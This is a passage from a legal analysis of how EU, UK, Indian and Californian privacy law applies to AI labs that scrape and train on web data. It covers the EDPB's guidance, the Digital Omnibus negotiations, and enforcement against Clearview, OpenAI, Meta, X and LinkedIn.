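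The exception for data that a person has manifestly made public covers some pages. The GDPR does not define the phrase, but the Court held in the Meta case that the person must have intended, explicitly and through a clear affirmative act, to make the data accessible to the general public. Someone who writes about her epilepsy on an open blog meets this condition. A user whose profile is public only because of the platform's default setting probably does not. India's Act leaves this question about default settings open.

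The exception is also narrow. In October 2024 the Court held that Meta could not rely on the privacy campaigner Max Schrems's mention of his sexual orientation at a public panel discussion to process other data about his orientation that it had obtained elsewhere. The exception covers only what people disclose about themselves, so it excludes a stranger's forum post about them and most news reports. Where it does apply, the lab still has to pass the legitimate interests test.

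For sensitive data that other people published and a crawler picked up by accident, the EDPB turns to *GC and Others*, a 2019 judgment about four people who had asked Google to remove links from the search results for their names. The links led to pages about matters such as a religious affiliation and a criminal conviction. The Court held that the ban on processing special category data applies to search engines, but only "within the framework of" the operator's "responsibilities, powers and capabilities". Google did not have to check the whole web in advance, and its duty arose when a person asked it to remove a link.

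The EDPB thinks a lab may be able to rely on the same reasoning if four conditions hold:

- Its processing has relevant similarities to a search engine's.
- It processes special category data only incidentally, despite measures to prevent this, and never on purpose.
- It is difficult or impossible to assess whether and how far the data includes special category data, and so to avoid collecting it.
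- The lab takes the measures within its power to keep such data from spreading.

The comparison with a search engine is the weakest of these conditions. Search engines and labs both collect data from the open web without specifically seeking sensitive data. But a search engine can remove a link soon after a complaint, whereas a lab cannot easily remove a fact from a trained model. The EDPB leaves each lab to work out which similarities are relevant.

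It compensates by requiring more of labs than the Court required of Google. A lab must filter before collection, delete special category data as soon as it identifies any, test whether outsiders can extract such data from the model, filter the model's outputs and monitor them after release. It must also delete data when a person's request plausibly indicates, even without proof, that the data is of a protected kind.

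The condition about difficulty will become harder to meet as classifiers improve. The EDPB expects labs to use state-of-the-art techniques and to keep up with new ones. A lab that could cheaply screen every page for health information but chose not to would have trouble claiming it could not have known what it collected.

The EDPB warns that *GC and Others* is not a general exemption, and other case law could limit its use further. In *Russmedia*, decided in December 2025, the Court required an online marketplace to identify advertisements containing sensitive data before publishing them and to check that the advertiser was the person concerned. A marketplace differs from a crawler because it hosts the advertisements on its own site, but the judgment shows that the Court does not always let a company wait for complaints before acting. However, a German appeal court extended the search-engine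 reasoning to AI training in 2025, when it allowed Meta to train on its own users' public posts.

### The four records in Europe

The woman's blog biography is the easiest for a lab to justify. She published it herself on an open site, so the balance favours the lab unless her blog disallows scraping. If she mentions her religion, the exception for manifestly public data covers that too. She still has more control than she would in India, California or Singapore, because she can ask for a copy of her data and object to the processing for reasons specific to her situation. If she objects, the lab must stop unless it has compelling grounds to continue.

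The EDPB's advice gives reasons both to include and to exclude the director's entry. It recommends official sources such as government registries because they are accurate. But it also mentions online directories and registers in which anyone can look up a person's name, address and contact details among the data that a lab might exclude as a safeguard. The entry concerns his work and he knows that it is public, so the effect on him is small. Necessity is the better argument against the lab, because a chatbot learns little from a list of directors. In 2017 the Court of Justice held that company directors have no general right to have their details erased from a register. Its reason was that others may need to know who ran a company, which does not extend to training a language model.

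The forum post about the neighbour's epilepsy is special category data that she did not make public. A lab without filters cannot lawfully hold the post. If the lab meets the EDPB's four conditions, collecting the post by accident may not break the law, but it must then find and delete the post. In India, by contrast, the lab has no legal ground however careful it is. The neighbour can demand deletion, but only if she learns that the lab has the post.

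The leaked résumé weighs against the lab in the balancing test, because the applicant does not know that anyone can open it. Pattern matching can easily remove a phone number, but a work history and a home address are harder to remove. The résumé may also mention a trade union or a disability, which would make Article 9 apply. A lab cannot tell from a web address that a recruiter published a file by mistake, so it can only look for résumés after collecting them. A regulator would probably judge the lab on whether it looked for them, and would not treat the whole crawl as unlawful because one file got through. The recruiter has almost certainly breached its duty to keep the file secure.

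### Is the test too strict or too lenient?

Critics on the industry side argue that no lab can meet these conditions at web scale. The EDPB gives them some support by admitting that it is "not obvious" how a controller can demonstrate compliance for datasets whose contents it does not know. Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026) attributes the problem to regulators' "maximalist readings" of EU privacy law. *Making Data Protection Fit for the Age of AI* (2026), from the Brussels think tank CERRE, argues that legal uncertainty has hindered European AI development. It adds that developers and the people whose data they use sometimes have the same interests, for example in models that reflect Europe's linguistic and cultural diversity.

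In its draft, the EDPB partly addresses the difficulty of complying at scale. It asks for many measures only "where feasible" or to the greatest extent possible, lets large crawls use a public notice, and accepts that some sensitive data will get through. Developers already filter billions of documents to improve quality, so scale alone is a weak reason for not complying.

The reply is weaker for special category data, where the lab must be able to demonstrate that its measures are effective. A health condition has no fixed format that a pattern can match, so detecting it in dozens of languages takes good classifiers, which are scarcest for smaller languages. A strict reading of that requirement could lead developers to drop Estonian or Maltese forums, which would protect the people on them but leave models worse at those languages.

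Privacy advocates make the opposite criticism, that the test legitimises mass scraping. The company does the balancing itself, and outsiders seldom see the result. People who have never dealt with the lab must discover the scraping and then object, and by then the model may be finished. The EDPB concedes that people find it difficult to exercise their rights or keep their data from being scraped.

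One reply is that requiring consent would effectively ban web-scale training, and probably ordinary search engines too. Another is that companies bear the burden of proof and can fail the test, as the voice generator does. Both replies are legally sound, but the protection depends on regulators asking for the company's assessment and checking it against the data, and nobody has much reason to ask when a lab never publishes its sources. The criticism is most persuasive for people like the neighbour, who neither published the data nor can easily find it. For the blogger, who chose to publish on an open page and can look up her own domain, the test is a reasonable compromise.

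### The Digital Omnibus

In November 2025, the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to several digital laws, partly to settle this argument. It would add an Article 88c to the GDPR that recognises developing and operating AI as a potential legitimate interest, according to Digital Watch's *Proposed GDPR changes target AI development*. Controllers would still have to show necessity, pass a balancing test, minimise data, be transparent and give people an unconditional right to object. ztfr.eu's *The Digital Omnibus and AI* describes a new Article 9(2)(k), which would create an exception for special category data that ends up in training sets.

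The member states in the Council agreed their own version on 21 October 2026 and published it as document ST 14756/26. It moves the AI rule to Article 88bis. KIberblick describes its main points, and the table compares them with the Commission's proposal and the current position.

| Issue | Now, on the EDPB's reading | Commission, November 2025 | Council, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal basis for training | Legitimate interests, if the company passes the test | The same, written into the GDPR | The same, written into the GDPR |
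| Right to object | For reasons specific to the person; the company can refuse on compelling grounds | Unconditional | The existing right, confirmed for all AI processing |
| Special category data | Possible if incidental and the *GC and Others* conditions hold | New exception for data in training sets | New exception for incidental remnants only; delete them when found or, if that is technically impossible, keep them out of outputs and away from third parties |
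| Definition of personal data | Covers anyone identifiable by means reasonably likely to be used | Narrower | Unchanged, with a separate rule on pseudonymised data |

For ordinary personal data, neither version would change much in practice, because regulators already accept legitimate interests as a possible basis. In *Digital Regulation*, the law firm Osborne Clarke similarly describes the Commission's proposals as a gain in legal certainty, not a fundamental reversal of policy. The larger change concerns special category data. A lab would no longer have to argue that it resembles a search engine, and would rely on an exception in the text of the law.

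The Council's rule on pseudonymised data would matter little for a raw crawl, which contains names in plain text. It could help a lab that buys a dataset in which the seller has replaced names with codes. If the lab could not identify anyone, the data would not count as personal for that lab.

The Council's position changed several times. In March, Latvia objected that an exception for one technology undermines the GDPR's technological neutrality (Council of the EU, 2026). The EDPB and the European Data Protection Supervisor, who oversees the EU's own institutions, had already concluded in February that the AI article was unnecessary. According to *Unpacking the EU Digital Simplification Omnibus*, both added that if legislators kept the article, the text should clarify the balancing test and the right to object, and strengthen transparency.

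A compromise text of 15 April opposed the article, and Agence Europe ran the headline *EU Council definitively closes door to use of personal data by AI*. Tar and Newman (2026) reported in *AI systems may rely on ‘legitimate interest,’ EU simplification package draft says* that a draft of 21 May again allowed AI developers to rely on legitimate interests. In late June the Council presidency withdrew the package from a meeting of ambassadors because too few states supported it, according to Tar (2026) in *EU 'Digital Omnibus' talks delayed after latest draft lacks member-state support*. Ireland took over the presidency in July and finished the negotiation.

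### The objection from noyb, and Germany's vote

The sharpest criticism came from noyb, the Austrian privacy group that Schrems founded. Its *AI* (2026) argues that under Article 88bis the commercial interests of AI companies would generally prevail over people's fundamental rights, even for people who were never customers and for posts written decades ago. It also argues that the article's safeguards add nothing, since the provisions they refer to, Article 21 on the right to object and Article 24 on organisational measures, already apply to all processing.

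noyb is right about the safeguards. The Council's version would give people a weaker right to object than the Commission's, because Article 21 lets a company refuse an objection if it has compelling grounds. But noyb overstates the effect by describing AI processing as automatically lawful. According to KIberblick, Article 88bis relies on the existing legitimate-interests provision, so the balancing test would remain.

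A subtler risk is that courts and regulators would weigh the interests differently once the law names AI training as an acceptable purpose. Industry and civil society groups had raised related worries earlier in the year, with some fearing that the amendment could become a loophole for large-scale processing without consent, according to IAPP's *A view from Brussels*.

Reports conflict on how Germany voted. According to noyb, the Council approved the text with Germany's support. Duffy (2026), in *Die Kampagne von Big Tech gegen den Datenschutz in Europa*, writes that the German government's support helped restore many of the Commission's proposals. But Rudl (2026), in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, reports that Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against the Council's position, and KIberblick repeats this.

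Rudl's account is more specific, naming the three dissenting states and giving some of Germany's reasons. Germany wanted an impact assessment first and objected to a rule that would stop websites from repeating a cookie request for four months. KIberblick adds that Germany considered trade secrets too weakly protected. Austria's complaints also concerned trade secrets and access to data, according to APA-OTS's *Österreich fordert mehr Rechtssicherheit und Innovationskraft im europäischen Datenrecht* (2026). None of these reasons is an objection to the AI article. Germany most likely supported that article during the negotiations and then voted against the package as a whole, which would make the reports largely compatible.

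The European Parliament must agree on its position before it can negotiate with the Council. It expects to do so in February 2027, but its political groups were still far apart in early October, according to *EU-Staaten entscheiden über Cookie-Banner, KI-Training und Co* (Stroebele Romero, 2026). Until the institutions agree on a final text, the existing GDPR applies, and the EDPB's draft is a lab's best guide to how regulators view scraping.

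### The United Kingdom

The UK kept the GDPR in its own law after leaving the EU, so the same articles on legitimate interests, notice and special category data apply there, with some amendments. The regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, consulted on generative AI during 2024 and published its conclusions that December. It considered legitimate interests the only legal basis available for training on scraped personal data under current practices.

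The UK Information Commissioner's Office was stricter on necessity after its consultation on generative AI than at the start. Developers have to show why they cannot obtain the data another way, for example by licensing it from publishers that collect it openly from the people concerned. The regulator also classes scraping as high-risk "invisible processing", because people do not know about it, and expects developers to carry out a data protection impact assessment. It warned that developers will probably struggle to pass the balancing test if they are so opaque that people cannot exercise their rights.

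Parliament has since exempted some purposes from the balancing test, but not AI training. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 created a list of "recognised" legitimate interests that need no balancing, including national security, crime prevention and emergencies.

The EDPB's guidelines do not bind anyone in the UK. *GC and Others* still applies there because the Court of Justice decided it before the end of 2020, when EU law stopped applying, although the higher UK courts may depart from it. A lab that had collected the post about the neighbour's epilepsy could therefore make the search-engine argument in a British court, where the EDPB's four conditions would be persuasive at most.

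## When a country's law reaches training done abroad

A lab in Texas can hold a blog biography from Lyon and a forum post about a neighbour in Pune without employing anyone in France or India. Whether EU or Indian law protects those two people depends on territorial scope, the rules that decide whether a country's law applies to processing done elsewhere. These rules mostly require that the company have an office in the country, serve customers there, or monitor people there.

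### Offices, customers and monitoring

Article 3 of the GDPR uses all three links. Article 3(1) covers processing in the context of the activities of an establishment in the EU, wherever the computers are and even if the establishment does not do the processing itself. In *Google Spain*, Google's Spanish subsidiary only sold advertising, but the Court of Justice held that EU law applied to the American parent's indexing because the advertising made the search engine profitable. By the same reasoning, a US lab with a sales office in Munich would struggle to keep its training runs outside the GDPR, since the office sells what the training produces.

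Article 3(2) of the GDPR applies to companies with no establishment in the EU when they process data about people who are in the EU, and the processing relates to offering those people goods or services, including free ones, or to monitoring their behaviour there. An offer requires some sign that the company intends to serve people in the EU, such as taking orders in a European currency. A website that is merely accessible there is not enough.

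Monitoring matters most for a scraper with no European customers. The most detailed ruling on it comes from a UK case about Clearview AI, the American face-search company. In October 2025 the Upper Tribunal, which hears appeals, held that monitoring does not necessarily require active "watchfulness", according to A&O Shearman's *Upper Tribunal finds in favour of ICO*. The law firm DAC Beachcroft reports that collecting, sorting and storing data for later profiling is enough. Someone else can do the profiling, so Clearview's collection was related to its clients' monitoring.

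A lab could argue that it scrapes to collect text, not to profile people. The EDPB's 2019 guidelines on territorial scope partly support this, because they do not treat every online collection of personal data as monitoring and look at the purpose, especially any later profiling. The draft scraping guidelines do not address the question directly. The law firm Baker McKenzie thinks the GDPR will probably cover scraping from abroad. That is a sensible assumption for a company planning its compliance, but it stretches the monitoring test rather far for an ordinary language model. It does fit a lab whose customers use the model to compile dossiers on named people.

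Section 3(b) of India's Act applies to processing abroad only if it is connected with offering goods or services to people in India, so monitoring them is not enough. The 2022 draft also covered profiling, but the government left that out of the final bill. A face-search company with no Indian customers would therefore fall outside the Act no matter how many Indian faces it stored. Section 17(1)(d) frees Indian contractors from most duties when they process data about people outside India for a foreign client, so a Bengaluru firm hired by a US lab to clean European web pages would not have to meet India's consent rules.

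California's CCPA covers a company that does business in the state if it meets the revenue test, if it buys, sells or shares the personal information of at least 100,000 residents or households, or if it earns at least half its revenue from selling or sharing such information. The Act does not define doing business, but selling subscriptions to Californians almost certainly counts. A small startup that scrapes Californian blogs for its own model and sells no data can fall below all three thresholds. The GDPR has no minimum company size.

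### One lab, with and without a launch abroad

Suppose the Texas lab has no office in Europe or India and earns $200 million a year from American customers, some in California. It scrapes open pages about people in France and India, then stores the pages and trains a chatbot on them in Texas. The table shows which laws apply to this data, assuming India's duties take effect in May 2027.

| Step | GDPR | India's Act |
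|---|---|---|
| Scraping pages from Texas | Only if it counts as monitoring or serves a planned European launch | Only if it serves a planned Indian launch |
| Training in Texas | Same answer as for scraping | Same answer as for scraping |
| Keeping the chatbot out of both markets | Only if the lab or its clients monitor people in the EU | Does not apply |
| Offering the chatbot in both markets | Applies | Applies, except to data within the public-data exclusion |

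The CCPA applies to the lab throughout, but it protects only California residents, so the people in France and India get no protection from the lab being in the United States.

If the lab offers no goods or services in India or the EU, the neighbour in Pune has no claim under India's Act, although a lab in India would have no legal ground under the Act to process the same post. For the GDPR to apply, a neighbour in Lyon would have to persuade a regulator that training a chatbot amounts to monitoring her.

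Launching the chatbot changes the legal position of both women. The lab now offers a service in the EU, and it could hardly deny that training the chatbot relates to that service. It might still argue that Article 3(2), which refers to offering services to "such data subjects", applies only if the person on the scraped page is also a potential customer. This defence is weak, because a chatbot open to everyone in France is offered to the neighbour too. In India, the Act would now cover the forum post as well.

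A lab that decides to enter Europe only after training could argue that its original scrape fell outside the GDPR. But storage is also processing, so if the lab keeps the corpus to improve a chatbot it sells in France, the GDPR would apply to that corpus from the launch. The lab could avoid this by deleting the corpus before the launch, which would leave the question of whether the model itself contains personal data.

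### When the model itself is personal data

The same question arises if the lab doesn't operate in Europe but publishes its model, and a company in Lyon downloads it. The EDPB's *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024), requested by the Irish regulator, answers it in general terms. It rejects the idea that training always turns personal data into anonymous statistics, and asks regulators to judge each model separately.

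A model built to give out details from its training data, such as a clone of someone's voice, cannot be anonymous. Any other model is anonymous only if the likelihood of getting personal data out of it is insignificant for every person in the training data. This test covers direct extraction and answers to queries, including accidental disclosures. Regulators must consider every means that the developer or anyone else is reasonably likely to use, given the cost, time and available technology. A public model may therefore need tougher testing than one only a company's employees can use.

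The developer has to supply the evidence for this claim. The EDPB lists how the developer chose its sources, what it filtered out, how it trained the model and how the model withstood known attacks. Differential privacy, for example, is a relevant training method that limits how much any single record can influence the result. Passing a test against one attack is evidence of resistance to that attack only. If a regulator cannot confirm the claim from the documents, it may find that the developer has breached its duty to demonstrate compliance.

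Few general-purpose models trained on the open web are likely to meet the EDPB's anonymity standard. The Pythia models reproduced email addresses from their training text, and a model would fail the standard over a single person's data. Filtering a chatbot's answers would not be enough for a developer who publishes the weights, because regulators must also consider direct access to the model.

*EDPB sheds light on anonymisation and web scraping for generative AI* (2026), from Malta's regulator, the IDPC, reports that the Board adopted new anonymisation guidelines in July 2026. The guidelines take account of *EDPS v SRB*, a 2025 judgment in which the Court of Justice accepted that pseudonymised data need not be personal data for every recipient. A developer might now argue that a model is personal data for some holders and not for others. That argument is unlikely to succeed for a public chatbot,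 since any user can enter a person's name.

### Hamburg's contrary view

Five months before the opinion, Hamburg's data protection regulator, the HmbBfDI, had reached the opposite conclusion. Its *Large Language Models and Personal Data* (2024) uses the example of an invented woman, Mia Müller. A language model splits her name into fragments such as "M", "ia", "Mü" and "ller", and training records how likely one fragment is to follow another in context. The HmbBfDI argued that these relationships describe language, whereas an IP address or an exam script is information about a particular person. It also argued that extracting training data takes expertise, money and access to the original corpus for checking, so the effort may be legally disproportionate. In 2023, Denmark's regulator had compared a model to a statistical report.

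If the HmbBfDI was right, storing a model needs no legal basis, and people can demand access or deletion only for a system's inputs and outputs. A company in Lyon could also use the Texas lab's model without worrying about how the lab trained it.

The argument about fragments would also imply that no computer file contains personal data, since every file stores names as numbers. The EDPB points out that information can relate to a person even when it is encoded. *Machine Learners Should Acknowledge the Legal Implications of Large Language Models* (2025) adds that models can store facts about people as well as exact passages. The argument about effort is stronger, especially for someone who appears once on an obscure page. But Pesch (2025), a law professor in Erlangen, notes in *Stellungnahme zur Konsultation der BfDI zum datenschutzkonformen Umgang mit personenbezogenen Daten* that users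 can get training data from a chatbot with a question as simple as "Who is …". Pesch concludes that pretrained models are personal data because someone is likely to identify at least some of the people in them.

Hamburg has since moved away from its position. In May 2025, HmbBfDI's *Meta starts AI training with personal data* (2025) warned Facebook and Instagram users that models irrevocably incorporate their training data. Citing two independent sources, Pesch reports that the HmbBfDI expressly abandoned its view at the Cologne court hearing on Meta's training. HmbBfDI's annual report, *Tätigkeitsbericht Datenschutz 2025*, confirms that the EDPB's opinion has replaced the 2024 paper.

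Courts have also disagreed in copyright cases about whether models store their training data. In November 2025 a Munich court held that OpenAI's model contained reproductions of nine song lyrics, while the English High Court held that Stability AI's image model stored no copies of the works used to train it. Simmons & Simmons' *Do LLMs actually store data?* (2025) favours the English reasoning and Hamburg's original view, and expects the Court of Justice to settle the matter. But the English ruling gives Hamburg only limited support, because information can be personal data without being a copy of anything. For example, a model that reliably reports a private person's illness in its own words may disclose her health information without infringing copyright.

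### Companies that use an unlawfully trained model

Suppose a regulator finds that the Texas lab trained its model unlawfully. The company in Lyon has an EU establishment, so the GDPR applies to its use of any personal data in the model. The EDPB expects the company to have checked appropriately where the data came from and whether a regulator or court has found an infringement. This check should be more thorough when the use poses greater risks to the people in the training data. If the company relies on legitimate interests, the unlawful training counts against it in the balancing test, and filters that keep personal data from coming out may count in its favour.

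If the model is anonymous, the GDPR does not apply to running it, and the unlawful training does not make its later use unlawful. This gives developers a strong reason to claim anonymity and regulators a strong reason to ask for proof.

Regulators can also fine the developer that trained the model or order it to erase part of the dataset, all of it, or the model itself, as long as the order is proportionate. An order to delete the model would be hard to justify if retraining could solve the problem.

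In practice, a company that buys a model can apparently satisfy the HmbBfDI, Hamburg's data protection authority, with good filters and an incomplete account of the training data. The regulator considers it hardly possible to prove that a developer trained a large language model lawfully, because the data usually comes from the open web and nobody can document it completely. It therefore concentrates on the safeguards in the finished system. It used the EDPB's opinion to assess LLMoin, the Hamburg administration's text assistant, and concluded in October 2025 that there were no fundamental objections. Filters, a blocklist for people who object or ask for deletion, and a limited group of internal users were enough.

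### Enforcement abroad

The fines against Clearview are the clearest test of enforcement against a company with no presence in Europe. Regulators in Italy, Greece and France each fined it €20 million in 2022, and France added €5.2 million in 2023 because Clearview had not complied. The Dutch regulator fined it €30.5 million in 2024 and said it would examine whether the company's directors were personally liable. Clearview replied that it had no office or customers in the EU and that the Dutch decision was unenforceable. In October 2025 noyb, which filed a criminal complaint against the company in Austria, said Clearview ignored the EU decisions. Clearview had also refused to delete its images in Canada.

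Clearview contested the British case, in which the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) fined it £7.5 million in May 2022 and issued an enforcement notice. The First-tier Tribunal overturned both in 2023 because Clearview's customers were by then foreign law enforcement and government bodies, whose activities it held were outside the GDPR. The Upper Tribunal held in *The Information Commissioner's Office v Clearview AI Inc* (2025) that this was a legal error, and that the lower tribunal must decide the rest of the appeal on the basis that the regulator had jurisdiction. The courts had still ruled only on jurisdiction when Clearview got permission to go to the Court of Appeal on 19 December 2025, according to the ICO's *UK Upper Tribunal hands down judgment on Clearview AI Inc* (2025).

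Italy's case against OpenAI went differently because OpenAI risked losing its Italian users. On 20 March 2023 a fault let some ChatGPT users see the titles of other people's conversations. OpenAI had no EU establishment at the time, so each national regulator could act against it on its own territory. Italy's regulator, the Garante, ordered it on 30 March to stop processing Italian users' data. OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy and restored it four weeks later, after publishing more about its training data, adding an age check and giving Europeans a form to object to the use of their data for training.

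In November 2024 the Garante fined OpenAI €15 million and ordered it to run a six-month information campaign in the Italian media. The alleged breaches included having no legal basis for training, according to ADVANT Nctm's *Why did the Court of Rome annul the Data Protection Authority's order*. The Court of Rome annulled the whole decision on 18 March 2026 after considering only the first of OpenAI's ten grounds. PPC Land's *How Europe's AI privacy rules are being gamed* reports that the court found Italy had no right to judge the company. According to Rijo's *Italian court annuls €15M OpenAI GDPR fine on jurisdictional grounds*, this was because OpenAI had opened an Irish subsidiary in 2024. Under the GDPR's one-stop-shop rule, the regulator in the country of a company's main EU establishment leads cross-border cases.

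The ruling leaves open whether OpenAI had a legal basis for its training. OpenAI is still subject to the GDPR, which the Irish regulator also enforces. But a company under investigation can apparently change regulators before the decision by opening an office, and the new regulator may have other priorities.

Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026) sums up the European record as one fine and "zero survivors". That count omits the €5 million fine that the Garante imposed in 2025 on Luka, the American company behind the companion chatbot Replika. It also leaves out the emergency order, which led OpenAI to change its service within a month, while the one fine it counts produced nothing.

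Regulators can put pressure on a foreign company mainly by restricting its access to their market, since American courts generally do not enforce other governments' fines. In January 2025 the Chinese lab DeepSeek told Italy's Garante that European law did not apply to it, and the Garante then ordered it to stop processing Italian users' data. The app had already disappeared from Italian app stores. Under India's Act, the Data Protection Board can likewise advise the government to block a company's service in India after fining it at least twice.

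This pressure has done more to change privacy notices, objection forms and access to the service than the handling of data already collected. No European regulator appears to have ordered a developer to delete a general-purpose language model over scraped personal data. A lab that wants European or Indian customers therefore has good reason to plan for the laws there before it trains, but Clearview has shown that a company that doesn't want those customers has little to fear from those laws.

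## What labs collect and leave out in different countries

The threat of losing access to a market works only on companies with users there, and regulators have used it most effectively against companies that train on those users' posts. A social network knows which country an account belongs to, can notify its owner, and can leave a country's accounts out of a training run. A developer that crawls the open web usually can't tell where the people on its pages live. Regulators in Europe and Brazil have changed when and how social networks train on public posts, but nobody appears to have documented a lab crawling one country's pages differently from another's.

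### Meta's public posts

In March 2024 Meta told Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC) that it planned to train its language model on public posts by adult Facebook and Instagram users in the EU. The DPC supervises Meta for the whole EU because the company's European headquarters are in Dublin. Users had until 26 June to object, according to Privacy Laws & Business' *Ireland, Hamburg DPAs take action on Meta's AI training model*. noyb filed complaints in eleven European countries, the DPC also raised concerns, and Meta paused the plan in June. RTÉ reports that Meta also held back some of its AI models from the EU that year.

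Meta also paused its training plans in the United Kingdom, at the ICO's request. In September 2024 Meta announced that it would go ahead there with a simpler objection form, and the ICO stressed that it had not approved the plan. Meta could therefore start training on British posts months before French ones, although UK and EU law set nearly the same test.

On 2 July 2024, Brazil's data protection authority, the ANPD, ordered Meta to suspend the part of its new privacy policy that allowed training on public posts, and set a fine of R$50,000 for each day of non-compliance. The ANPD found that Meta had explained too little, made it too hard for users to object, and used children's data without enough protection. It also found that Meta had wrongly relied on legitimate interests for posts that could contain sensitive data. The ANPD lifted the order on 30 August, after Meta accepted a compliance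 plan.

In Europe, the EDPB issued an opinion on AI models in December 2024 at the DPC's request. Meta then revised its AI training plan and announced on 14 April 2025 that it would resume the plan, as Fortune's *Meta is once again playing with fire in Europe* (2025) reports. It would use adults' public posts and comments, and people's questions to its Meta AI chatbot. According to Brussels Signal (2025), it would leave out private messages and public data from under-18s' accounts. Until then, HmbBfDI noted, Meta had not trained its AI on European users' Facebook and Instagram data.

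A German consumer association, Verbraucherzentrale NRW, asked the Higher Regional Court of Cologne on 12 May to stop Meta's AI training, and the court refused on 23 May (heise online, *Urgent decision*). On a preliminary review, the court found no breach of the GDPR or of the Digital Markets Act, an EU law on large platforms, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Germany*. It accepted that Meta had no less intrusive method that would work as well. It also gave weight to Meta's safeguards, which, according to Mondaq, included removing addresses and licence plate numbers, announcing the plan in 2024, and letting users object before training began.

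The court's treatment of sensitive data is the most contested part of the ruling. Heise online's *Cologne ruling* reports that Meta may train on health information that users share on its networks. The court allowed this even though public posts can also include data about minors. Louisa Specht-Riemenschneider, Germany's federal data protection commissioner, called the decision "unbelievable". The urgent ruling does not bind other courts, so a full trial could still end differently.

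noyb, which sent Meta a cease-and-desist letter on 14 May, argued that Meta should have asked for consent. This argument is much stronger against a social network than against a crawler, because Meta can put a question in front of every user. Meta's best reply is that a model trained only on volunteers' posts would learn less about the languages and places of people who ignore such requests. That is plausible for small language communities. It is less convincing for English or German, which Meta could learn from a fraction of its users.

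Hamburg's regulator had opened urgent proceedings to keep German users' data out of Meta's training for at least three more months, according to Taylor Wessing (2025). It dropped them after the Cologne ruling, and training started on 27 May, about a year later than Meta had planned (Freshfields (2025)). Users could still object after that date, but only to keep their data out of future training. heise online's *Meta is allowed to use your public data* therefore urged readers to object by 26 May, though it doubted how much this would help. An objection to Meta also doesn't stop other companies from copying the same post.

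Leaving out children's accounts protects the data in those accounts, but not what adults post about children. If a mother posts publicly about her twelve-year-old's illness, the post stays in because it comes from an adult's account. The neighbour with epilepsy has the same problem if the stranger writes about her on Facebook instead of a forum. Meta notifies the stranger, who can object or make the post private, but it doesn't notify the neighbour.

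Users outside Europe and Brazil have had less choice. In September 2024 Melinda Claybaugh, Meta's global privacy director, told an Australian Senate inquiry that Meta trained on Australian adults' public posts and did not offer them the opt-out it offered Europeans. She attributed the difference to European law. Few companies have said so clearly that they treat similar public posts differently depending on where the author lives.

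### X and LinkedIn

X trained its chatbot Grok on public posts by users in the European Economic Area (the EU plus Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway) before Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC) intervened. On 8 August 2024 the DPC asked Ireland's High Court for an urgent order. X agreed to suspend its use of posts it had processed between 7 May and 1 August, according to the DPC's *The DPC welcomes X's agreement to suspend its processing of personal data* (2024). The judge noted that X did not introduce safeguards until months after it began processing the posts, and did not give them to all users at once.

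The case ended on 4 September, when X made its undertaking permanent (Data Protection Commission (2024)). BNN Bloomberg (2024) reports that the undertaking included a commitment to delete the posts collected in those three months. The judge had said that X seemed to be using the posts to train a version of Grok, but the DPC's announcement of the settlement does not mention deleting or retraining a model. X may have deleted the posts and kept a model trained on them.

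In April 2025 the DPC opened a formal inquiry into whether X had lawfully trained the Grok models on public posts (Data Protection Commission, 2025). It does not appear to have announced a decision. In Switzerland, which is outside the EEA, the regulator closed a preliminary investigation of X in March 2025 after finding that users could object to training on their public posts (FDPIC, *Conclusion of preliminary investigation X formerly Twitter*, 2025).

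In September 2024 members discovered that LinkedIn was training AI on their data by default. It had excluded data from the EEA and Switzerland before a regulator ordered it to, but members in countries such as India and the US had to opt out in their settings. LinkedIn also included British members at first, then suspended training on their data that month after the ICO raised concerns. In March 2025 it told the DPC that it wanted to include European members from November. CNPD's *LinkedIn and your data* (2025), a notice from Luxembourg's regulator, advised users to object before 3 November because the AI system could not "unlearn" their data afterwards.

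LinkedIn also excluded private messages. The Dutch regulator raised concerns before the DPC intervened (Owen and Verbraeken, *LinkedIn will limit the volume and nature of user data*). Training began on schedule, but on less data than LinkedIn had proposed. Hong Kong's regulator also responded to the policy change. It had recently co-sponsored a resolution on training data that more than 130 members of the Global Privacy Assembly, a network of privacy regulators, adopted unanimously (PCPD, 2025). The resolution affirmed that AI training must comply with privacy law and called for more cross-border cooperation on enforcement.

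The table compares the changes each company made during or after a regulator's intervention. The entries for Meta in the EU come from the Data Protection Commission's *DPC statement on Meta AI* (2025), and those for LinkedIn come from its *DPC statement on LinkedIn AI Training* (2025).

| Case | Timing | Data left out or deleted | Notice and objections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta, EU | Start moved from June 2024 to May 2025 | More removal of identifiers and more filtering of datasets | Notices to all users in both years; an easier objection form that works inside the apps; more time to make old posts private |
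| Meta, Brazil | Suspension for two months | Data from under-18s' accounts, until the ANPD decides the matter | Notices by email and in the apps; a simpler form, also open to people without accounts |
| X, EEA | Permanent end to the use of the disputed posts | Deletion of public posts from 7 May to 1 August 2024 | No new commitment in the settlement |
| LinkedIn, EEA | Start in November 2025, as LinkedIn had proposed | Fewer kinds of data from a shorter period; better exclusion of under-18s; filters for sensitive Pages and Groups, including trade union content | Clearer notices; an opt-out switch and an objection form |

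The regulators mostly improved notices and objection forms, which help only people who read them and act in time. LinkedIn's reduction in data protects everyone, including members who never open their settings. The filter on trade union pages is also practical, because LinkedIn can recognise such a page by its subject without deciding whether each post is sensitive.

The DPC did not certify any of these arrangements as lawful. It wrote that it "has not approved, or found compliant" LinkedIn's training, but that the changes had addressed its concerns enough that it saw no need to intervene for now. It also required reports on how well the safeguards worked, from Meta in October 2025 and from LinkedIn within five months of starting.

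### The Irish regulator's own count

The DPC handled the Meta and LinkedIn plans through supervision, a voluntary process in which it comments on a product before launch. *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Innovation* (Data Protection Commission, 2026), a review of this work published in September 2026, reports that the DPC dealt with companies over about 180 AI products and services from 2021 to 2025, and that most of these engagements ended in recommendations. The companies included Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and TikTok. They also included DeepSeek, although it had told Italy's regulator in January 2025 that European law did not apply to it.

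AI made up a quarter of the Irish Data Protection Commission (DPC)'s engagement with companies by May 2026, and generative AI accounted for 79% of that share, according to a talk by deputy commissioner Cathal Ryan that Linkomies reported in *Ireland DPC prioritises AI and prepares to issue a report*. Arthur Cox counts 1,222 DPC supervision engagements in 2025, 498 of them with multinational technology companies.

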